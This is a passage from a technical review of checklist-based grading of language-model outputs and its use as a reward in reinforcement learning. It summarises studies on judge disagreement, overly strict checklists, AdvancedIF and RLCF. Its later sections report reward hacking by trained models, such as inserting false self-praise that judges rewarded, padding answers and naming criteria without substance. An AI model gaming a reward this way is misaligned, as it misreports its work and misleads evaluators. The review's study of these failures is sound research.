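Both sets of ratings favour the lists written after seeing answers. However, the researchers preferred those lists for 28 requests and the others for 19, a gap that could easily be chance. The two sets also disagree about comprehensiveness, which seeing answers should improve most. The answers may have suggested a few items that the request didn't call for, which would explain the small drop in the first row.

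One way to limit that problem is to use the answers only for ideas. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) gives the model a pool of answers and prompts it to turn any striking detail into a broader quality that the user's request requires. For example, if one answer is a hotel questionnaire that asks about breakfast, the checklist item might be whether the questionnaire covers the main parts of a stay.

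Another option is to draft the list using some of the answers and then grade the others with it. Someone comparing two models could read ten questionnaires from each, without knowing which model wrote which, then revise the list, freeze it and apply it to the rest. They could still discover requirements they hadn't foreseen, but would find it much harder to favour one model. Any new criterion has to work for every answer, not just the one that prompted it. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), which describes a tool for deriving scoring rules from outputs, makes a similar point.

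### Rewriting disputed clauses without human grades

Reading and grading sample answers takes a person's time. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim tested a way to improve grading instructions using only model judges. If several judges give different verdicts on the same clause, its wording may be unclear, and another model can rewrite it.

Han and Kim used three datasets that people had already graded. SummEval contains news summaries that experts rated from 1 to 5 on four qualities. The HealthBench sample contains medical conversations, with physicians' verdicts on whether each answer met a criterion. USR contains conversational replies that annotators rated on six qualities. Han and Kim set aside 20% of each dataset for improving the instructions and tested the results on the rest.

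The procedure had four steps:

1. An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, split the instructions for SummEval and USR into 41 sub-criteria. With HealthBench's 34 existing criteria, which it left unchanged, this made 75.
2. Five judges (three Claude models, a small GPT-6 model and a small Gemini model) marked each sub-criterion as pass, fail or not applicable for the examples set aside, and gave brief reasons.
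3. Han and Kim ranked the sub-criteria by how often pairs of judges disagreed. Five judges make ten pairs, so a three-to-two split counts as 60% disagreement and a four-to-one split as 40%. They selected at most half of the sub-criteria for each quality, and never more than five, which gave 23 in total.
4. The editor rewrote each of the 23 once, after seeing the examples that had split the judges and the judges' reasons. For 12 of them, it also had clear examples of a pass and a fail to attach.

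A further step was supposed to use code to check simple sub-criteria, but the editor found none that suited the four available programs. As a control, the editor also rewrote 23 sub-criteria drawn at random from those not selected. Only the final comparison used the human grades.

The judges then graded the remaining examples with the original and the rewritten instructions. Krippendorff's alpha measured their agreement with one another. Their agreement with people was measured by Kendall's tau for SummEval, Spearman's correlation for USR, and an F1 score for HealthBench, which is high only if the judges match the physicians on both yes and no verdicts.

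| Change after rewriting (95% interval) | Agreement among judges | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| HealthBench | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| USR | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

Only the rise in agreement among judges on SummEval, from 0.577 to 0.646, was significant after Han and Kim corrected for the number of comparisons. Agreement was also 0.074 higher than with the control edits, so the rise wasn't simply an effect of editing. Disagreement therefore helped find wording that the judges read differently. But the judges didn't agree more with the experts, and on all three datasets they agreed slightly more with people after the control edits than after the targeted edits, though these differences were small enough to be chance.

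The HealthBench result is weak evidence either way, because the rewritten criteria applied to only 15% of the test examples. Part of the SummEval gain may come from similarities between the models, since the editor and three of the five judges were Claude models.

Splitting the instructions into sub-criteria without rewriting those sub-criteria didn't help. On SummEval, agreement among judges fell from 0.577 to 0.556, and their agreement with the experts fell from 0.501 to 0.480, although the second drop could be chance. The judges still gave one score per quality, so this test doesn't show what would happen if they answered every sub-criterion separately.

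### When clear wording picks the wrong meaning

Han and Kim suggest that the editor sometimes settled an ambiguity in a way the human graders hadn't intended. The EvalGen study has an example of how this could happen. Every participant had a criterion against hashtags. One didn't want the model to list Nike if the tweet contained "#Nike", while another accepted "Nike" as long as the "#" was removed. EvalGen gave both the same code, which checked for the "#" character and matched the second person's grades but not the first's.

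Suppose five judges apply the original wording to an output that lists "Nike". Three pass it and two fail it, so four of the ten pairs of judges agree. An editor then rewrites the criterion as "The output must not contain the # character." Now all five judges pass the output and every pair agrees. If the human graders shared the first participant's view, the share of correct verdicts has fallen from 40% to zero. The editor could not have known this, because both readings were reasonable and the judges' reasons showed only how they had read the criterion.

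Han and Kim don't show that this happened to particular SummEval clauses, and averaging could also explain the result. They compared the experts' ratings with the average score of all five judges. Averaging already cancels much of the random variation between judges, so removing that variation might barely change the average even if every rewrite was right.

Some disagreement also arises when a grader misapplies a criterion that has only one reasonable reading. One HealthBench criterion is met only if the answer does not ask the user for more information. In a preliminary test, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that an answer had failed because it asked such questions, then marked the criterion as met. The physicians' meaning is clear, so plainer wording could fix this error. However, this criterion wasn't among the five HealthBench criteria that the procedure selected for rewriting.

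Han and Kim recommend using the judges' disagreements to find unclear clauses, and using a few human grades or the original instructions to decide what those clauses should mean. For the hashtag criterion, this could just mean showing the developer one output that lists "Nike" and asking whether it should pass.

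## Grading security reports: how added items and self-revision change the standard

Han and Kim's editor reworded only the clauses that judges disputed. A common shortcut is to have a model review a whole checklist for gaps and ambiguity, which also lets it add and delete items. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues tried this on checklists for grading security reports. After four rounds of review by Claude Opus 5.5, the share of correct reports that passed had fallen from 97% to 6%.

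### Reports with planted flaws

Asgari and colleagues invented twelve cloud computing systems and wrote an inventory of each one's settings. The task was to report a system's security problems, and a judge graded each report against the inventory. Every system had two problems that the report had to include and minor weaknesses that the report could omit.

In one system, anyone on the internet can read a folder of payroll files. Logging is also off, so there is no record of who has read them. A correct report states both problems, but it doesn't have to mention that the system's storage accounts lack resource locks, which protect against accidental deletion.

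Each system had two correct reports and four with a single flaw. Of the flawed reports, one left out a problem, one invented a problem, one put a real problem in the wrong place, and one exaggerated the consequences. The researchers had planted the flaws, so they knew the right verdict on all 24 correct and 48 flawed reports.

One researcher, who knew the planted flaws, wrote six checklist items per system. Opus wrote twelve per system from the inventory alone. Three judges (Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5) then applied the lists under the all-must-pass rule.

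| Correct reports passed | Hand-written items | Model-written items |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no checklist, Sonnet | 95.8% | 4.2% |
| Same items as one paragraph, Sonnet | 97.9% | 4.2% |
| Each item scored from 1 to 5, Sonnet | 95.8% | 8.3% |
| Yes/no checklist, range over the three judges | 95.8% to 100% | 0% to 4.2% |

With Sonnet as judge, every flawed report failed under both sets of items in all three layouts. The content of the items changed the pass rate of correct reports by about 90 points, while the layout and the choice of judge changed it by a few points.

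### Items that nobody requested

One of Opus's items for the payroll system required the report to recommend disabling anonymous access to the files. That is good advice, but the task was to report problems, and none of the correct reports on this system gives any advice. Other items required the report to mention the missing resource locks or the lack of logging on a second storage account that wasn't exposed.

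In a simpler example from *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), a user wants exactly three bullet points about Paris, without the word "travel", and the checklist includes the unrequested item "Is the response engaging?"

A request can imply requirements it doesn't state, such as rest breaks on a walking tour for elderly people. These differ from unrequested items, but the two can be hard to tell apart. Many security teams, for example, would consider a report without recommendations incomplete, even if the request didn't mention them.

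Opus was also at a disadvantage because the researcher who wrote the other items already knew which two problems counted. Opus's instructions described the reports as covering "missing controls" and didn't say that any weakness was optional. A missing resource lock is a missing control, so it was reasonable for Opus to require reports to mention it. The experiment therefore shows how much damage unrequested items can do, but it doesn't show that Opus would have written them if it had known what a report had to contain.

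The requirement to write exactly twelve items may also have encouraged padding, but this can't be the main explanation. Only 20.8% of correct reports passed when graded on just the four items that Opus ranked highest. In a separate draft, Opus could choose any number of items from four to ten, and 5.6% of the correct reports in a larger set passed.

The larger set also exposed a weakness in the hand-written items. For each system, the researchers added one more real security problem to the inventory, which the checklist authors never saw. A report that had been correct now omitted something important and should have failed, but the hand-written lists passed all twelve of these reports. Their perfect record on the original flaws evidently depended a lot on the author knowing what to look for, which a person grading real reports wouldn't know.

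Expanding the checklist from two hand-written items to six raised the share of flawed reports it caught from 52.1% to 100% without changing the share of correct reports it passed.

### How small errors add up

Even a list of reasonable items can fail many good answers under the all-must-pass rule. Let $q_j$ be the share of good answers that item $j$ wrongly fails. If these errors are independent, the share of good answers that pass all $m$ items is

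$$\prod_{j=1}^{m}(1-q_j)$$

If an answer must pass ten items that each wrongly fail 5% of good answers, and the items' errors are independent, about 60% of good answers pass ($0.95^{10}$). That share would be 95% if all ten items failed the same answers, and 50% if no two items failed the same answer. Checking the items one at a time wouldn't reveal much of the problem, since each judges about 19 in 20 good answers correctly.

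A single unrequested item can cause most correct reports to fail the checklist. If 96% of correct reports fail that item, at most 4% can pass the whole checklist, however good the other items are.

Asgari and colleagues report that multiplying the items' pass rates predicted the real pass rate to within two points. This is weak evidence that the errors were independent, because they did the calculation separately for each system, using only three correct reports each time. If all three reports fail the same item, the predicted and real rates are both zero, regardless of the results on the other items.

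Current benchmarks require an answer to pass every item on lists this long. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) tests models on 70 questions about workplace spreadsheets, with an average of about eleven items per question and a maximum of 30. The best model, Gemini 4 Argon, passed on 38.3% of its attempts. If the judge wrongly failed 1% of items on faultless answers, about 90% of those answers would pass an eleven-item list. If it wrongly failed 5% of items, only about 57% would pass.

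An error rate of 5% is plausible, since the best judge that Peng and colleagues tested on research reports had a balanced accuracy of 94.7%. The judge in *GDP.xlsx* may make fewer mistakes, because it can open the spreadsheet and many of the checklist items give the expected value. There is also good reason to grade strictly here. One failed answer listed only six of the nine tenancies the user had asked for, and someone planning around that table could lose money.

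The simplest way to reduce false fails is to let a report pass despite one "no". When Asgari and colleagues did this with Opus's draft checklist, the share of correct reports that passed rose from 5.6% to 69.4%. Three rounds of rewording by a model had left the share at 5.6%.

The 69.4% covers only correct reports, though. Tolerating a "no" also lets flawed reports through, so a short list without overlapping items should require a "yes" on every item. In the larger set, the hand-written list for the payroll system caught five of the six flawed reports. Four of those five failed exactly one item, so with one "no" allowed, the list would have caught only one flawed report.

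A developer who tests a checklist mostly on flawed answers can easily miss that it is as strict as Opus's draft. The draft caught 98.6% of flawed reports, so its accuracy would be 89% on a test set where 90% of the reports were flawed. If half the reports were correct, its accuracy would be 52%, about the same as tossing a coin.

### Whether a different judge would help

The three Claude judges agreed closely when they used checklists, but not when they gave general grades. In one test, they graded reports from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and usefulness, and only top marks counted as a pass. Haiku passed 12.5% of the correct reports, Sonnet 56.2% and Opus 79.2%. Malaquias's judges also agreed less closely on general grades than on checklists.

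These judges all come from one company, which may exaggerate their agreement. Peng and colleagues compared strong judges from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and found that only about 16% of their errors overlapped on research reports, and about 21% on records of coding agents. Some errors came from judges adding conditions that weren't in the item, such as particular wording, so a judge can apply an unrequested requirement even when the checklist has none.

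*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* seems to point the other way. It examined the most confident errors made by Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of written verdicts. Ordinary language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, and more expensive models from the same companies repeated those errors. The two results may be compatible, because Peng and colleagues counted all errors, including careless ones, while a confident error that every judge repeats could come from unclear wording or an unusual human label. Changing the judge might fix a careless error but is unlikely to fix one caused by unclear wording.

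Small judges may not apply the items properly. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) reversed the meaning of medical checklist items without changing the answers. The judge, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, changed its verdict in only 16.8% of cases for one model's answers and 32.2% for another's. Not every verdict should have changed, since an answer that never mentions exercise fails both an item that requires recommending it and one that requires advising against it. But the rates are still low enough to suggest that the verdicts often depended little on what the item required.

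### Dividing a failure among the items

When a correct report fails a checklist, the checklist's author needs to know which items caused the failure. Counting every "no" would count a report three times if it failed three items. Asgari and colleagues instead divide each report's failure equally among the items that received a "no".

To see why the split is equal, let $F$ be the set of items that a report fails, and suppose the checklist's items are added one by one in random order. The report passes until the first member of $F$ is added, and fails from then on. Each member of $F$ is equally likely to be added first, so each causes the failure with probability $1/|F|$. An item outside $F$ never changes the verdict, so its share is zero. This average over all possible orders is called the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among contributors.

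After four rounds of review by Opus, every correct report failed three items on the payroll system's list. One required advice on closing off the files, another a mention of logging on both storage accounts, and the third a mention of a minor weakness such as the missing locks. The three items can be added in six orders, and in each order the first item added is enough to make a report fail. Each item comes first in two of the six orders, so it gets a third of the blame for each failed report, or 1.0 in total across the three correct reports.

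An item's credit is its share of the failures of flawed reports. Credit alone can be misleading. A, B and C also had the most credit, at 1.39 reports each, because every report failed them, good or bad. Blame needs care too, since deleting only A would not make any of the correct reports pass. They would still fail B and C. The shares therefore have to be recalculated after each change to the list.

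A more useful figure for deciding whether to keep an item is its number of unique catches, meaning flawed reports that no other item fails. In the hand-written list, only the logging item failed the report that left out the logging problem, so without that item the report would have passed.

### Four rounds of revision without labels

The revising models received the inventories and the current checklists, but no reports or human verdicts. They were told to look for ambiguity, gaps, items a judge might misread, and flaws that no item would catch.

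| Starting from the hand-written items | Correct reports passed after four rounds |
|---|---|
| No revision | 97.2% |
| Opus, two runs | 5.6% and 11.1% |
| Haiku | 5.6% |
| Sonnet | 63.9% |
| Opus, keeping the number of items fixed | 72.2% |
| Opus, only deleting or merging items | 100% |

In Opus's runs, the number of items that required advice rose from 1 to 13 across the twelve systems. The instruction to look for gaps encouraged Opus to add items, and without labels it could not learn that advice was optional.

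Labels made a large difference. When Opus revised its own draft after seeing 36 reports marked pass or fail, the share of correct reports passed rose from 5.6% to about 83%, and the new list caught every flawed report. It had dropped the requirement for advice and added an open item on whether the report mentioned every other real weakness in the inventory. That item caught all twelve reports with an omission that the hand-written lists had missed. (Four of the twelve were among the labelled examples, so Opus had seen the kind of omission to look for.)

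Further revision without labels undid this. Opus deleted the open item from nearly every list, describing it in one note as "the vague completeness check". Its lists then caught only three of the twelve omissions in one run and one in the other. Sonnet replaced the open item with a fixed list of weaknesses, which also caught three. Haiku added a statement to some items that there was nothing further to find, and its lists caught eight.

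These edits were more reasonable than they sound, because the inventories given to the models contained no further weakness, so the open item seemed to do nothing. Any item that guards against a rare fault will look unnecessary to someone who has never seen that fault.

Asgari and colleagues also found that 78 of the 186 items deleted across all revision runs had a unique catch, while only two carried any blame. Their conclusion that models delete the useful items and keep the harmful ones is probably overstated. The hand-written lists carried almost no blame to begin with, so the models had little to remove. The researchers also matched old and new items by similarity of wording, so an item could count as deleted even if its requirement survived in a longer one. In one run, five of the six hand-written items for the payroll system counted as deleted, although the revised list still covered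 the exposed files and the logging.

Having the model test its own list didn't help. It wrote sample reports, each with an intended verdict, and the judge agreed with at least 71 of the 72 verdicts in every round. But the reports intended as passes all met the model's own standard, including its requirement for advice, so the test couldn't reveal that the standard was wrong.

*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) had more success without human labels. It adds items and then, like recursive rubric decomposition, removes those that favour a weak model's answers over a strong model's. Two rounds raised its average correlation with expert-checklist rankings from 0.364 to 0.428. This is consistent with the security results, because an item that every answer fails lowers all the scores equally and leaves the ranking unchanged, but under all-must-pass grading it would make every answer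 fail.

Standard validation checks may also miss harmful revisions. *When Rubrics Backfire*, a 2026 workshop paper, reports that natural-looking edits could pass these checks and still lower a judge's accuracy on the intended task by up to 27.9%.

### Summaries and answers with human labels

The security reports were synthetic, so Asgari and colleagues repeated the tests on two datasets that people had labelled. The labels in SummEdits show whether a summary of a conversation is consistent with what the speakers said. Those in RAGTruth show whether an answer or news summary contains anything its source text doesn't support. Opus wrote ten general items for each dataset, in order of importance.

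| Items used by the Sonnet judge | SummEdits: good passed | SummEdits: bad caught | RAGTruth: good passed | RAGTruth: bad caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, overall verdict | 91.1% | 76.0% | 80.6% | 88.1% |
| First 3 | 86.3% | 77.4% | 77.5% | 92.5% |
| First 6 | 79.5% | 80.8% | 55.6% | 96.2% |
| All 10 | 76.7% | 83.6% | 41.2% | 95.0% |

On SummEdits, using the full list lowered the percentage of good summaries passed by 14 points and raised the percentage of bad ones caught by less than 8 points. On RAGTruth, going from three items to ten lowered the percentage of good summaries passed by 36 points and raised the percentage of bad ones caught by less than three. Three items did about as well there as an overall verdict, but ten did much worse.

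One RAGTruth question is why Oracle has two chief executives. According to the sources, its founder stepped down and named two people to replace him. One answer gave this as the reason, and the annotators accepted it. The judge failed the answer on two items, one against inferences that go beyond what the source directly supports and one against unsupported answers. More than half of the 40 good answers to questions failed the item against inferences, because answering a question from several passages usually takes some inference.

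Here, the judge passed 75.0% of the good responses when it read the same ten items as one paragraph and gave a single verdict, compared with 41.2% when it judged each item separately and all had to pass. With the paragraph, it could overlook one borderline inference in an otherwise faithful answer, whereas a single "no" on the separate items failed the answer. With the security reports, the correct answers plainly lacked what Opus's items required, so a more forgiving layout couldn't make them pass.

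Revising the checklist again helped when Opus had labelled examples and hurt when it didn't. After Opus saw 48 labelled RAGTruth responses, its revised list passed 71.4% of the good responses kept for testing, up from 42.9%, and caught nearly as many bad ones as before. Two rounds of self-review lowered that pass rate to 48.2%. Opus had removed an exemption for slight errors in minor details, reasoning that a misquoted date is still unfaithful, which is a defensible standard but not the one the annotators used.

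### Deciding which revisions to accept

Asgari and colleagues propose checking each change before accepting it, much as programmers review code changes. Their strongest method, which they call a gate, combines two sets of rules.

The first set uses the attribution figures from labelled answers. The gate blocks any deletion of an item that has a unique catch, any addition of an item that carries blame, and any rewrite that causes a false fail or loses a unique catch. The second set freezes items that a person wrote or that came from labels, so a model can't delete or rewrite them. It also blocks any new item that fails more than half of all reports.

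Without the freeze, attribution did not stop the models from deleting the open item. Each system had only one report with the unforeseen omission, and to keep the test fair, the gate couldn't use the label of the report it was about to grade. That left no evidence that the item was needed, so the gate allowed the deletion.

With both sets of rules, the revised hand-written lists passed 91.7% to 95.8% of correct reports on the eight test systems, and the lists taught from labels still caught every unforeseen omission. One run in ten went wrong because Sonnet rewrote the open item so heavily that the gate treated it as new, and the share of correct reports passed fell from 75.0% to 58.3%.

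Refusing every revision would have protected the lists just as well, with less work. After Opus's first run, for example, the gated version of the hand-written lists still caught none of the unforeseen omissions. A gate is worth using only if it lets useful changes through, and the one encouraging case is on RAGTruth. When Opus had to keep the number of items fixed there, the revisions accepted under the attribution rules alone raised the share of good responses passed from 71.4% to 85.7% and the share of bad ones caught from 89.3% to 92.9%. Adding the freeze blocked those improvements too, because every item on that list had come from labels.

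## AdvancedIF and RLCF: checklists used to train models

Developers also use checklists to train models by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, receives a score for each (the reward), and becomes more likely to write answers like the ones that scored well. Mistakes in a checklist do more damage here than in a benchmark, because the model learns to do whatever the checklist rewards, including behavior the developers didn't intend.

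### From a score to a reward

In a common training method, GRPO, the model writes several answers to each request, often eight, and what counts is how each compares with the rest. If answer $k$ has reward $R_k$, its advantage is

$$A_k = \frac{R_k - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

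Suppose a model writes eight hotel questionnaires, all too vague to help anyone write a review. The judge correctly fails seven of them on the helpfulness item, so they meet 2 of 3 items. The eighth opens with "This questionnaire will help you write a great review", and the judge wrongly passes it on that item. This would be one wrong verdict out of 24 in a benchmark. But in training, the eighth answer gets an advantage of 2.65 and the others get −0.38, so the model learns to add the sentence, and once most answers contain it, the judge gets most verdicts on that item wrong.

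The model also learns from checklist items that the user didn't request. If a checklist wrongly requires security reports to give advice, and one of the model's eight reports happens to do so, the model learns to give advice. If an answer must pass every item to earn a reward, an item that all eight answers fail makes every reward zero, and the model learns nothing from that request.

### AdvancedIF's conversations

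*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark and a training method. The benchmark has 1,645 conversations in three categories. Some consist of a single request with at least six instructions. Others require the model to use instructions or details from earlier in the conversation. The rest test whether the model obeys a system prompt, which gives standing instructions for the whole conversation.

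For AdvancedIF, experts wrote the prompts and checklists by hand. The same expert wrote each prompt and its checklist, so the checklist should reflect what that person meant, although they were writing for a benchmark and didn't need the answer. The experts kept only prompts that a model had failed to follow, which makes the benchmark harder than ordinary use. An answer passes only if the judge model, o3-mini, finds that it meets every item.

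| Answers passing every item, November 2025 | Conversations | Items per list | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single complex request | 402 | 7.44 | 86.9% | 83.4% | 75.9% |
| Earlier turns matter | 736 | 6.08 | 73.9% | 73.3% | 61.8% |
| System prompt | 507 | 9.81 | 72.8% | 67.3% | 53.8% |
| Average of the three | | | 77.9% | 74.7% | 63.8% |

Newer models have since replaced all three. Checklist length isn't the main reason scores were lower in longer conversations. If GPT-5 had met each item as reliably in those conversations as in single requests, and its failures had been independent, it would have passed about 89% of the second category and 83% of the third.

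### A trained list writer and a trained judge

For training, He and colleagues needed far more checklists than experts could write. They therefore trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick on several thousand expert lists and compared its output with lists it hadn't seen. The paper doesn't report recall of the experts' items separately, but combines it with precision, the share of the model's items that experts had also written, as

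$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

which rose from 0.639 to 0.790. If precision and recall were equal, a seven-item list would typically miss one or two of the experts' items and include one or two others. That looks much better than the untrained generators in RubricBench, though the two studies matched items differently.

AdvancedIF also trained a judge in two stages. The judge first learned to imitate experts' verdicts and reasons on about 5,000 prompts. It was then trained on about 14,000 more, with a reward equal to the share of its verdicts that matched the experts'. Its F1 score against human verdicts rose from 0.515 to 0.656 after the first stage and to 0.728 after the second.

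Finally, a third copy of Maverick trained on these lists and verdicts, with rewards that followed the all-must-pass rule. In one of the paper's examples, a user wants hikes in the Ozarks with each trail's name in bold, italics and underlining. An answer that meets the other six items but puts the names only in bold would get no reward, just like an answer with no hikes.

The model's average pass rate on AdvancedIF rose from 51.4% to 58.1%, with the largest gain on system prompts (42.4% to 51.5%). The final grading used o3-mini, which wasn't the judge used in training, so the model can't have gained only by exploiting its training judge. But Surge AI supplied both the benchmark and the training prompts, and the gains on other benchmarks were smaller. On MultiChallenge, a benchmark of 273 conversations, the score rose from 37.4% to 40.3%, or about eight conversations. On IFEval, it rose from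 89.9% to 90.0%.

### All-must-pass or partial credit

He and colleagues also tried rewarding the share of items met, and a mixture of the two rewards.

| AdvancedIF pass rate | Single request | Earlier turns | System prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.7% | 51.0% | 42.4% | 51.4% |
| All-must-pass reward | 66.4% | 56.4% | 51.5% | 58.1% |
| Share of items met | 49.8% | 64.4% | 46.5% | 53.6% |
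| Half of each | 55.7% | 53.3% | 49.5% | 52.8% |

(The paper prints 55.7% as the last average, but the three scores average 52.8%.) All-must-pass did best, as one might expect because the benchmark uses the same rule. The paper suggests that all-must-pass teaches a model to complete the whole list and that partial credit lets in more of the judge's errors. Neither idea explains why partial credit lowered the score on single requests by 11 points but gave the best score on earlier turns. If those two figures were in the wrong columns, partial credit would be somewhat worse throughout. This is weak evidence for all-must-pass because there is only one result per reward and the pattern is odd.

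Surge AI later reported a gain of 8.4 points on AdvancedIF from training with partial credit. It trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on about 900 requests with expert checklists, and based the reward on the share of items met. The company sells this kind of data and helped build the benchmark, so the result needs some caution. But its checklists had a median of 19 items, and the model initially met only 58% of items on similar requests. It would almost never have met every item on a list that long, so a reward that required all of them would have given it very little to learn from.

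With partial credit, an answer can make up for missing an important item by meeting easy ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested this on medical questions by editing answers from an untrained model. Naming an extra concrete item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9. A model trained on this reward met more of the benchmark's detailed criteria (32.1%, up from 26.6%), but its score on separate criteria agreed by physicians fell from 54.1% to 26.0%. It answered "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both physician criteria, one of which was about not burying the referral in text.

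Putting the same items into a few groups, and giving credit only when every item in a group was met, recovered a third of the loss. A fuller version also cancelled a group's credit for faults such as delaying urgent care. It reached 36.8%, still well below the untrained model. A model did all this grading, but the result is consistent with how weighted sums work. Surge's items were all meant to be essential, which may be why partial credit caused fewer problems there.

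### Answers that praise themselves

Early in their experiments, He and colleagues found that the model added remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, and that the judge rewarded them. They added two requirements to every checklist: the answer must be clean, without oddities such as long self-evaluations, and it must be complete, without a cut-off final sentence.

The paper says this fully solved the problem, but the evidence is a few examples in which the better answers drop the false claims and still don't meet the requirements. In one, a teacher wanted five jokes about numbers, with about half mentioning fruit or vegetables. Without the extra items, the model followed most of the jokes with a note on how they met the requirements. With the extra items, it gave only the jokes, but all five mentioned fruit or vegetables. In another example, a user wanted a birthday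 invitation with only five exclamation marks. A model trained with the original judge kept rewriting the invitation and saying that it now met the limit. A model trained with the improved judge wrote one invitation without that claim, but used ten exclamation marks.

*OPD Before RL* (2026) lists other tricks besides self-praise: mentioning the grading criteria, repeating an item's wording without the substance, and saying what an answer should discuss without discussing it. For each item, the paper's judge decides whether an ordinary grader would pass the answer and whether the answer still deserves to pass if such tricks are ignored.

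### RLCF and reward models

In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan and colleagues used checklists to choose the better answer in each pair. They applied this method, called Reinforcement Learning from Checklist Feedback (RLCF), to 130,000 requests from real chatbot conversations.

A Qwen model with 72 billion parameters wrote each checklist after seeing answers from four smaller Qwen models, and gave each item a weight from 0 to 100. The model in training, with 7 billion parameters, then wrote two answers to each request. The large model scored both answers on each item from 0 to 100, averaging 25 attempts. If a program could also check the item, the item's score was the average of the program's result and the large model's score. The answer with the higher weighted average became the preferred one. Training used only the 40% of pairs whose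 scores differed most on at least one item.

In the checklist for a request to make a sentence with "dense", containing the word had weight 100, and being coherent and grammatical had weight 75. An item's influence also depends on how far apart the judge's scores for different answers are. If two answers score 60 and 50 on an item with weight 100, and 90 and 10 on one with weight 75, the second item has six times the effect. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) shows that such imbalances can arise even when the judge correctly separates answers that meet an item from those that don't.

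Early on, the model sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer itself, so Viswanathan and colleagues added an item with weight 100 to every checklist. It requires the answer to address the request directly, contain no off-topic material, and use a suitable tone.

The RLCF researchers also trained a model on checklists written from the request alone. On FollowBench, which adds constraints to a request level by level, that model fully met 72.8% of requests, compared with 75.3% for the model trained on checklists written after seeing answers and 71.4% before training. On InFoBench, the two kinds of checklist did about equally well, at 84.3% and 84.1%. Seeing varied answers therefore seems to help, but the paper's description of it as crucial goes too far. The paper also describes weights only for the checklists written after seeing answers, so the weights may account for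 some of the difference.

The main comparison was with reward models such as Skywork and ArmoRM, which learn from people's preferences and give each answer one overall score. Another version used the same 72-billion-parameter judge without a checklist.

| After training on preferences from | IFEval, prompts fully met (strict) | InFoBench, items met | FollowBench, requests fully met | Arena-Hard, win rate | AlpacaEval, win rate |
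|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 72.5% | 78.1% | 71.4% | 42.8% | 36.2% |
| Skywork | 68.0% | 82.0% | 69.5% | 50.3% | 41.5% |
| ArmoRM | 70.2% | 83.5% | 70.4% | 46.4% | 38.1% |
| Judge without a checklist | 68.9% | 76.1% | 70.3% | 44.4% | 33.4% |
| RLCF | 72.6% | 84.1% | 75.3% | 48.4% | 37.1% |

The last two benchmarks compare answers with GPT-4's and adjust for style or length. RLCF was the only method that didn't lower any of these scores. Its gain on IFEval was tiny by the strict count, but its score rose from 75.0% to 77.3% by the looser count. Skywork did better on both general benchmarks. RLCF's clearest advantage was on benchmarks that count how many stated requirements an answer meets, which is close to what it trained on.

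The comparison with the same judge is the most useful because it comes closest to isolating the checklist's effect. Programs explain only part of the gap. Without them, the RLCF model fully met 73.8% of FollowBench requests, compared with 70.3% for the version with no checklist. In one case, a user wanted a greeting translated into Spanish. Without a checklist, the judge gave 100 to both a correct translation and a string of fragments in several languages. With a checklist, it gave the correct translation 95.2 and the fragments 0.

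### A better reward can be a worse measure

Despite these results, checklists aren't necessarily a better measure of quality than reward models. Viswanathan and colleagues tested this separately on RewardBench, which measures how often a method picks the better of two answers. On its harder conversations, the checklists scored 80.7%, compared with 89.9% for the reward model Skywork and 76.8% for another, ArmoRM. On reasoning, the checklists scored 88.5%, Skywork 98.1% and ArmoRM 97.3%. On safety, the checklists scored 71.4%, Skywork 93.0% and ArmoRM 90.5%.

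These lists came from the request alone, so they may have been weaker than the ones used in training. The two tasks also differ, because RewardBench counts every pair, including close ones, whereas RLCF discards pairs that score similarly on every item. A method can therefore be mediocre at close comparisons and still improve a model through training. A reward model that scores answers slightly higher for some irrelevant feature may do well on RewardBench, but training with it can make that feature much more common in the trained model's answers.

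*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a model reward hacks, meaning it raises its score without doing what the score is supposed to encourage. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, and three stronger models checked the items that the training judge had newly passed. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, all three rejected 39% of the new medical credit at the start of training and 65% by the end. With a stronger judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 21%.

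The most common error, in about a third of cases, was passing a two-part item when the answer met only one part. GPT-4 made the same error with the painting challenge in InFoBench.

A better judge can't make up for what the checklist leaves out. After medical training with the stronger judge, judges using the checklists preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without them preferred the original model's on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's score rose by 1.07 for completeness but fell by 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. Mahmoud and colleagues found that 90.2% of the weight in these checklists rewarded including something, and only 8.6% depended on accuracy or on avoiding something. Such a checklist might rank ordinary answers reasonably well, because a longer and more complete answer is often better, but it stops working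 when a model has learned to add material just to satisfy it.

### When every verdict is right and the answer gets worse

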